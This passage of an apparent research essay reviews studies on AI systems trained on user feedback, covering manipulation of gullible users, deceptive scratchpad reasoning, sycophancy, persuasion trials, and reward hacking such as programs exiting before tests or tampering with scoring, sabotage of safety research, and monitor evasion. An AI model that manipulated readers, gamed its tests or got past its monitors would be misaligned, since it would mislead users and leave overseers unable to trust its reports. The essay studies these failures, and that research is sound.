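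People often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that influencing readers would raise the reward, that training finds the behaviour that raises it, and that the resulting answers change what real people think or do. For example, a chatbot might learn to flatter people who ignore flattery, or a system might be very persuasive even though persuading readers never raised its reward.

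### What people's ratings reward

Everitt and colleagues used causal diagrams to show that, in theory, a system has an incentive to influence readers whenever its answer can affect the reader and the reader's response can affect the reward. In practice, the strength of this incentive depends on what people choose to reward.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers used a language model to flag conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, a moral judgement that wasn't really their own, or a plan that went against their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below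 average where users had acted on the chatbot's moral verdicts or sent messages it had drafted, often because those users already regretted it.

So users seem to rate conversations lower when they notice and regret being influenced, and to rate some conversations higher when they don't notice the influence. The patient who reads "Yes, certainly" and skips her check-ups would probably give a thumbs-up too, at least until the year was over. The evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Serious cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

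Instead of training a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, developers can train a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, collected 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the rate of answers that took over the user's judgement by much. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a reward based on human preferences will favour such answers. But picking the best of 32 answers applies much weaker pressure than thousands of training steps.

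### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on user feedback learns to influence users to get better ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more of the kinds of answer that had received a thumbs-up and fewer of the kinds that had received a thumbs-down.

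In one of the four settings, a user tells a chatbot therapist that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In another, a user asks for a flight booking, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot sees the error. In the third, a user wants advice about trying something risky, and in the fourth, a user's political questions reveal their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapist encouraged the drug use. The booking assistant claimed to have booked the flight, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The adviser left out the bad consequences of whatever the user was considering. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

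Nobody had told the models to manipulate anyone, and their safety training discouraged it, so the experiment is good evidence that training can teach models to exploit this kind of incentive. It can't show how often the incentive exists, because the researchers designed simulated users who rewarded bad answers. They concede that one setting, in which users who take the harmful action go on to have a good experience, is unrealistic.

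Their best reply is that a few such users are enough. In the therapy setting, they made most users independent and a small minority gullible, and only the gullible users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why, take a simplified case in which gullible users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 points and encouraging everyone averages 0.02, but a model that can tell the groups apart can average 1 by encouraging only the gullible users.

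Standard tests didn't detect this. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often barely changed after training, and the scores didn't change at all when only 2% of users were gullible. The model's written reasoning was also misleading. When it reasoned on a hidden scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A rule that forbids only intentional manipulation would be hard to enforce against a system whose written reasoning presents harmful advice as helpful.

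Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The second was a veto, in which another language model checked each conversation and removed the harmful ones before they could affect training. They tried several versions of the veto, including one with a written list of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

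In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about the booking, so the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. This is a nearest unblocked strategy, and a small network found it only by repeating what had scored well. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the blatant conversations, but the model learned blatant behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

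The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm didn't clearly increase. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an oracle would learn to influence people today to get more reward next month.

### Training on real users

Five months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

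ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its initial statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

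The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

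OpenAI withdrew the whole update, not just the new signal, so we can't tell from the rollback which change caused the problem. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The episode still shows that the combination can occur outside a simulation, and that asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect it.

Meta published a more controlled test the same year. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would mark an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to this prediction, and randomly assigned real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

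| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Because users were shown the three versions at random, the training must have caused the difference. The difference was small in absolute terms. Users leave a heart on about one message in a thousand, so the larger gain is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Users tend to leave hearts when they say goodbye, so a model trained with too much weight on hearts would keep adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Rewarding predicted hearts also penalized proper refusals, since users rarely give hearts to them. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

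This answers the question in a narrow sense, because a system rewarded for a reaction learned to get more of it from real people. But Han and colleagues counted hearts and didn't measure beliefs. A warmer answer might just be a nicer one, and nobody knows whether users of the third version came to believe or do anything different.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in production, reports that models trained to predict user signals such as thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the models predicted more thumbs-ups for long replies than for questions. An oracle trained this way would soon stop asking the patient what she means by "well". Users also gave many of their thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers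 kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

Developers still train systems on user signals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different time spans, so that developers can spot a trick and penalise the behaviour it produces. This might catch an answer that people like at first but later regret. But it also rewards a system for later effects, the kind of incentive that short episodes were supposed to remove.

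### How far an answer can move a reader

Persuasion trials do measure what people think, though researchers usually tell the system to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

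The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best persuaders in every group except the general public could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
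| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It cut their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment from 6.0 points to 4.1. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

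The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. For low-bandwidth oracles, this suggests that shorter answers help only partly. The limits removed about four points of persuasive effect, but a system restricted to about 50 words at a time was still as persuasive as a coached champion. Only a much tighter limit, such as a fixed list of answers, would leave no room for argument.

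An oracle might also influence people by tailoring answers to each reader, as the models did with gullible users in the simulated therapy sessions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results from earlier trials. In one, messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while in another, personalisation had only small effects and factual detail had much larger ones.

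In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, so the effect isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But most of these people had only a brief exchange with a stranger. Someone who consults an oracle every day might hear the same slant hundreds of times, and we can't learn the effect of that from a short trial.

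These results are mostly evidence of persuasion rather than manipulation, because the researchers told the AI to supply information, and most definitions of manipulation permit accurate, relevant facts. That judgment depends on the claims being accurate, however, and some were false. True and false claims were about equally associated with a change of mind, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A system rewarded only for changing minds would therefore have little incentive to be truthful, and its readers' reactions wouldn't give it one. The trial can't show that an oracle would acquire such a reward, because its AI was instructed to argue.

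### Asking a chatbot to decide

A system can also gain influence because people hand it decisions. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. By "oracle" they mean an authority people defer to, not a confined AI. They count it as oracle use when someone asks for an interpretation, verdict, decision or finished message, but not when someone asks for options or several points of view.

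To find out whether a chatbot's behaviour affects this habit, they analysed 11,273 conversations from an earlier three-week experiment with 1,015 people. Researchers had randomly assigned each person a chatbot that agreed with them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle use was 5.4% with the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% with the contrary one and 4.4% with the balanced one.

The difference is only about one percentage point, though that is roughly a quarter more than with the balanced chatbot. Taking a side seems to be enough to make people defer to a chatbot, since flattery would not explain why they also deferred to the contrary one. People with the agreeable chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others, while people with the contrary one increasingly asked it to judge whether something was right or reasonable.

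Cheng and colleagues also report that oracle use rose significantly over the three weeks with the agreeable chatbot (a correlation with time of 0.62) but not with the balanced one (0.40). This comparison is weak because the reported significance levels imply only about a dozen time points, far too few to tell the two correlations apart.

The chatbots' behaviour came from prompts, so the study can't show that training on ratings would produce it. The study also measures how people ask, not what they do with the answer, and someone might ask for a verdict every evening but ignore it.

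The study also suggests how ratings could encourage the habit. Its 200 crowdworkers preferred answers that settled a personal question to answers that helped the asker think, but they chose the second kind when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A developer who rewards immediate preference therefore rewards answers that settle the question. People may not notice the result, since only 12 of 52 participants who donated their chat histories could correctly name the role in which they used the chatbot most.

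### An experiment that would settle the question

The studies that train models on people's reactions don't measure readers' beliefs, and the trials that measure beliefs use models told to persuade. The missing experiment would train one copy of a model on answers that people read and another on answers that nobody reads, then measure how each affects new readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network on unread answers about 26 invented companies, but they had no real readers and didn't train a second copy on read answers.

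A low-stakes version could use five short puzzles spread over five days. Each participant asks, "Will I finish all five?", and the model replies with a probability and a sentence or two of explanation. Two copies of the model are scored by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. One copy is scored on participants who read its reply before starting, and the other on participants who never see the reply.

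Suppose 60% of people finish if they hear nothing, but only 10% finish after reading a discouraging reply. For the unread copy, the best answer is 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. The read copy can reduce that error to 0.09 by answering 10%, which discourages people from finishing. The incentive is known in advance, so the experiment tests whether training leads the system to exploit it.

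After training, the researchers would randomly give each new participant a reply from one copy, a reply from the other, or no reply. They would record how likely each person thought they were to finish, before and after reading, and then whether they finished. Asking people whether the reply had influenced them wouldn't be enough, because people judge their own use of chatbots badly. Detecting a fall in the finishing rate from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 people per group, which is well within the scale of the persuasion trials. Training a third copy on participants' ratings would test whether rewarding approval does more harm than rewarding accuracy.

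If the read copy discouraged people and the unread copy didn't, the read copy would have learned from the reward to influence people without anyone asking it to, and an output rule would have to be strict enough to contain that influence. If the two copies affected people equally, the case for a loose rule would be stronger, provided the read copy had tried some discouraging replies during training. Otherwise, it couldn't have learned whether such replies were rewarded, and a more capable model might still discover them.

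## Does the wording of the rule decide what the system learns?

If training teaches an oracle to influence its readers, rewriting the output rule will fix this only if the old wording caused it. An oracle may mislead a patient because its rule rewards doing so, but it may also mislead her after training on a good rule, because it learned something other than that rule.

The same wording can also have quite different effects depending on where developers use it. They can turn it into the reward rule, put it in the instruction that the model reads during training, or write it into documents that the model learns from.

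### A bad rule, or a good rule badly learned

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a system can come to pursue an unintended goal. In specification gaming, the system exploits a flaw in the rule that the designers didn't foresee. In goal misgeneralisation, the rule is correct, but the system learns a different goal that leads to good results in training but bad ones in new situations.

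In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) deliberately induced specification gaming in a language model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases and rewarded it when its programs passed. The model learned to write programs that exited before the tests could run or returned the expected outputs without computing them.

Bengio and colleagues describe the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, a video game agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, collecting the coin went together with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end rather than to find the coin.

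One can tell these failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward rule used in training. The rule is at fault when a program quits before its tests run, because that behaviour earns full reward. An agent that runs past the coin earns none, so the rule is already correct and rewording it would not help.

An oracle could fail in the same way as the agent. Suppose its reward rule is ideal and gives the highest reward to the answer that leaves each patient best informed. If nearly all the patients in training are recovering, the most informative answer is nearly always reassuring, so an oracle that learned to reassure people would get almost as much reward as one that learned to inform them. The reassuring oracle might then tell a patient who is about to stop her tablets that everything will be fine. To prevent this, the designers would need to include more patients with poor prospects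 in the training data. A real oracle could have a flawed rule and also learn it badly, as Bengio and colleagues note of AI systems in general.

### One reward, two instructions

The best evidence that wording matters comes from experiments that change only the training instruction. In October 2025, two research groups published a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it later when nobody asks for it.

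Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that passed the one test it could see and failed others. Ordinary training on these examples taught it to cheat. When the researchers added an instruction to every training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and removed it after training, the model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than after ordinary training. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although the training examples included no honest solutions. Wichers and colleagues think it learned correct syntax and the habit of following instructions from the dishonest examples.

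*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which leaves training with less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The usual training loss for an answer to which the model gives probability *p* is −ln *p*. If a model would give a dishonest program a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 60%, the loss is about 0.5, so there is much less for training to correct. (These probabilities are invented.)

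The meaning of the words affects what the system learns. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to the model tying its new habits to a fixed phrase and dropping them when the phrase disappears. If that were the whole explanation, any phrase would do. But when Wichers and colleagues used unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, the results were much worse. Tan and colleagues found that a description of a model that writes code with subtle errors prevented bad behaviour from spreading beyond code, while a very similar description that left out the errors didn't.

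These experiments trained models to copy answers, whereas an oracle with a reward rule would learn by reinforcement, producing its own answers and repeating those that scored well. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). As Jose and Stastny summarise the study, models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the reward was the same but the training prompt said that exploiting the tasks was acceptable, the models still exploited them, but this didn't lead to the other bad behaviour.

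Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and ran each version of the training five times. In every version, they told the model about the exploits. In one, they added to the prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that exploiting them counted as aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers would accept. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score, including whether the model would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to exploit the tests without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models with permission scored about as low as models that never learned to exploit anything.

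The UK AI Security Institute had found no such benefit a few months earlier. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model under six instructions, which ranged from asking it to exploit the tests to telling it not to. The model learned to exploit the tests under all six, soonest when the instruction encouraged it and latest when the instruction forbade it. On two of the misalignment evaluations, models trained with inoculation prompts had the worst results.

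Jose and Stastny's result deserves more weight because they used a model ten times as large and ran each condition five times, while Golechha and colleagues ran each once. Golechha and colleagues also had little misalignment for an instruction to prevent. In their main runs without inoculation, even the worst models trained with hints in the prompt averaged only 4% to 6.4% across the tests. Still, their result shows that permission doesn't reliably help across models.

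### Choosing words by their effects

Even where wording matters, a designer can't tell which wording will work just by reading it. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user always proposed the right answer to a sum, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, though few people would notice a difference in meaning.

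Wichers and colleagues found that a better way to predict how well an instruction will work as an inoculation is to measure how strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. The two had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The method failed in the fifth, where none of the instructions got the untrained model to cheat.

A successful inoculation may also leave the model with the behaviour, to be triggered by the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that exploited a loophole almost every time with the training instruction present and almost never without it. Africa and Holmes found that when a user typed the instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative. Replacing the English instruction with an artificial word that users can't type cut this to at most 8%. Their analysis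 suggests that the model still has the behaviour but users can no longer trigger it.

Their method failed on the task that tests whether a model agrees with a user's wrong answer, which is closer to an oracle's work than programming is. Plain inoculation may not be enough for such tasks either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares methods and introduces, alongside a coding task, a medical conversation task in which a model earns part of its reward by flattering the user. Africa and Holmes cite the comparison as evidence that inoculation gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

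Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a phrase can set off the behaviour by resembling the training instruction, even if it means the opposite. If developers inoculate an oracle with "Manipulate the reader" and then deploy it with the rule "Do not manipulate the reader", the rule might therefore trigger manipulation. The effect was smaller when models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

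Jose and Stastny also tried putting the permission in documents instead of the prompt. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic articles that described exploiting tests as a useful way for developers to find and fix vulnerabilities. The model seemed to accept this, since it defended the idea in debates and judged its own exploits more favourably. But after it learned to exploit the coding tasks, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, worse than every model not trained on such articles.

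The researchers suspect that the model already associated cheating with being bad, and that the articles changed what it said about cheating without breaking that association. A second set of articles said that systems that cheat tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. The model didn't already believe this, and after learning to cheat, it did judge by consequences more often. The explanation is plausible but tentative, since the experiment used one model and far less text than a developer might use. An oracle may be able to recite and defend its output rule without having learned to follow it.

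### Written rules and rewarded behaviour

Models can learn to break a rule even when the prompt states it clearly. In their main experiments, Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt and explicitly told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings, because the tests rewarded what the prompt prohibited.

Training on documents about good behaviour has a mixed record too. Jose and Stastny report that Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that this training raised scores on tests that resembled the documents. The improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training in reasoning. Jose and Stastny also describe a 2026 study in which Khursheed and colleagues trained models on examples of behaviour that followed a written constitution and found that adding synthetic documents did not improve alignment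 further.

How often models take forbidden or improper shortcuts depends heavily on how developers trained them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip a check or tamper with the function that scored them. The rate of such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, took them 0.6% of the time. Both models were given the same tasks, so the wording of the tasks can't explain the gap.

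Newer models also show the problem. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found in June 2026 that its estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended on how it scored the model's cheating. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. We can't tell from either case whether the training had rewarded such behaviour or the model had failed to learn from a reward that discouraged it.

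In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the forum users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had a model solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat. To avoid rewarding cheating, they discarded every solution in which the model cheated, then trained models on the rest without that prompt. GPT-4o cheated more often after this training, even though every solution it had learned from was correct.

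The examples included the reasoning that led to each solution. Half of that reasoning mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so training strengthened the habit of thinking about the tests as well as solving the problem. The dataset had only 146 examples, and GPT-4.1, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after the same training. But the result shows how a rule that judges every answer correctly could still teach an oracle a bad habit. If the oracle works out which sentence would make the patient stop her tablets, decides not to use it and answers her honestly, rewarding the answer may also strengthen the habit of looking for such sentences.

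### The case for training dynamics

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) attributes reward hacking more to training dynamics than to vague rewards. The company uses "dynamics" to mean which behaviours a model already shows, how much it can still gain from doing the task properly, and how these compete to shape what it learns. It published this research with an offer of free credits on its training service.

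The researchers asked small models to write short texts that met conditions such as "do not use any commas". They secretly rewarded an irrelevant word, often "silver":

combined reward = (1 − *w*) × task score + *w* × hidden score

The hidden score measures whether the word appears, and *w* sets how much it counts. If *w* is 0.2, a text that scores 0.8 on the task earns 0.64 without "silver" and 0.84 with it. Even if fitting the word in lowers the task score to 0.6, the text earns 0.68, so the model still earns more by including the word than by doing the task better without it.

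How soon the model exploited this depended partly on how often it already used the word. In stories about an ancient forest, "midnight" appeared 1.56% of the time before training and in half of the stories after 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% after 100 steps. A manipulative reply that an oracle almost never gives could become common in the same way if it earned more reward.

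The difficulty of the task also affected how quickly "silver" spread. When a text had to meet every condition to score anything, the model could hardly improve at the task, and "silver" appeared in half its texts after 38 steps. When the task had seven conditions and gave credit for each one met, the model could also learn the task itself, and "silver" took 77 steps to appear in half its texts.

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the reward the same and changed the prompt. For each prompt, the table shows the training step at which the model began using "silver" regularly, apparently from a single run.

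| Added instruction | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Don't write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

With the prohibition, the model started writing about metals sooner, perhaps because naming them made it more likely to write about them. Larger models handle "do not" better, so this may not apply to a capable oracle. In the UK experiment, after all, the model told not to exploit the tests was the last to learn to exploit them.

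Prime Intellect's experiments support a narrower claim than the one in its headline. Writing "silver" increased the reward only because the researchers put the word in the formula, and if *w* is zero, it adds nothing. The comparison of task difficulties also changed how the reward was calculated, so it can't show that the same reward produces different outcomes. The dynamics explain when a model finds a flaw that already exists in its rule.

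*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* more strongly supports the idea that a flawed rule need not lead to failure. It adds a penalty that stops training from changing how the model represents the prompt but lets its answers change. On three tasks, models trained with this penalty exploited the reward less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training with the same tasks and reward.

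*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) defends the older view that the reward is the problem. Developers can add a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and penalises cheating, but the monitor then becomes part of the reward and the model may learn to get past it, so the reward they give is still not the one they want. This is a reason not to expect any rule to be perfect. It doesn't establish how good a rule has to be before the model stops finding the remaining flaws during training, which may depend on the training dynamics.

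### Measuring how much a better rule would prevent

In the coding experiments, a better reward rule would have prevented essentially all the cheating. Jose and Stastny trained control models on the same kind of task with the loopholes closed, and these models didn't learn to exploit the tests or become more misaligned. Improving the instruction while keeping the old reward didn't stop the cheating during training, but it did keep the cheating from spreading in their replication. A better reward rule would not have stopped the agent that ran past the coin, and the models trained on honest solutions already had correct labels.

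We can't use these cases to estimate how common each kind of failure is among AI systems in general, because researchers designed most of the experiments to produce a particular kind. The flattery that followed OpenAI's 2025 update looks mainly like a fault in the reward, if the company is right that user ratings contributed to it. An outsider would need to know what the training rewarded to judge the cause of the failures in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra.

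A developer could measure what share of an oracle's misleading answers might be due to a flaw in its reward rule. Suppose the oracle misleads the reader on 200 of 1,000 new questions to which the truthful answer is unwelcome. The developer scores each misleading answer and a truthful alternative with the original reward rule. If the misleading answer scores higher in 150 cases, a flaw in the rule could explain those. In the other 50, the oracle gave an answer that the rule scores lower than the truthful one, which points to goal misgeneralisation.

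This comparison only identifies failures that the rule may have caused, since an oracle might have learned to reassure people for some other reason and happened to score well for it. So the developer should also correct the rule, retrain a copy from the same starting point on the same questions, and test it again. If the copy misleads readers 60 times instead of 200, the better rule prevented 70% of the failures. A third version could keep the old rule but train on a wider range of questions, including many whose answers are bad news, and a fourth could have both changes. Comparing all four would show how much each change helps and whether they work better together.

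Each version would need several training runs, because the same training can produce different results. Some test questions should also resemble the training instructions, or the developer could miss the conditional behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found. The method relies on people knowing the best answer to every test question, so it can't directly test the system on questions that only an oracle could answer.
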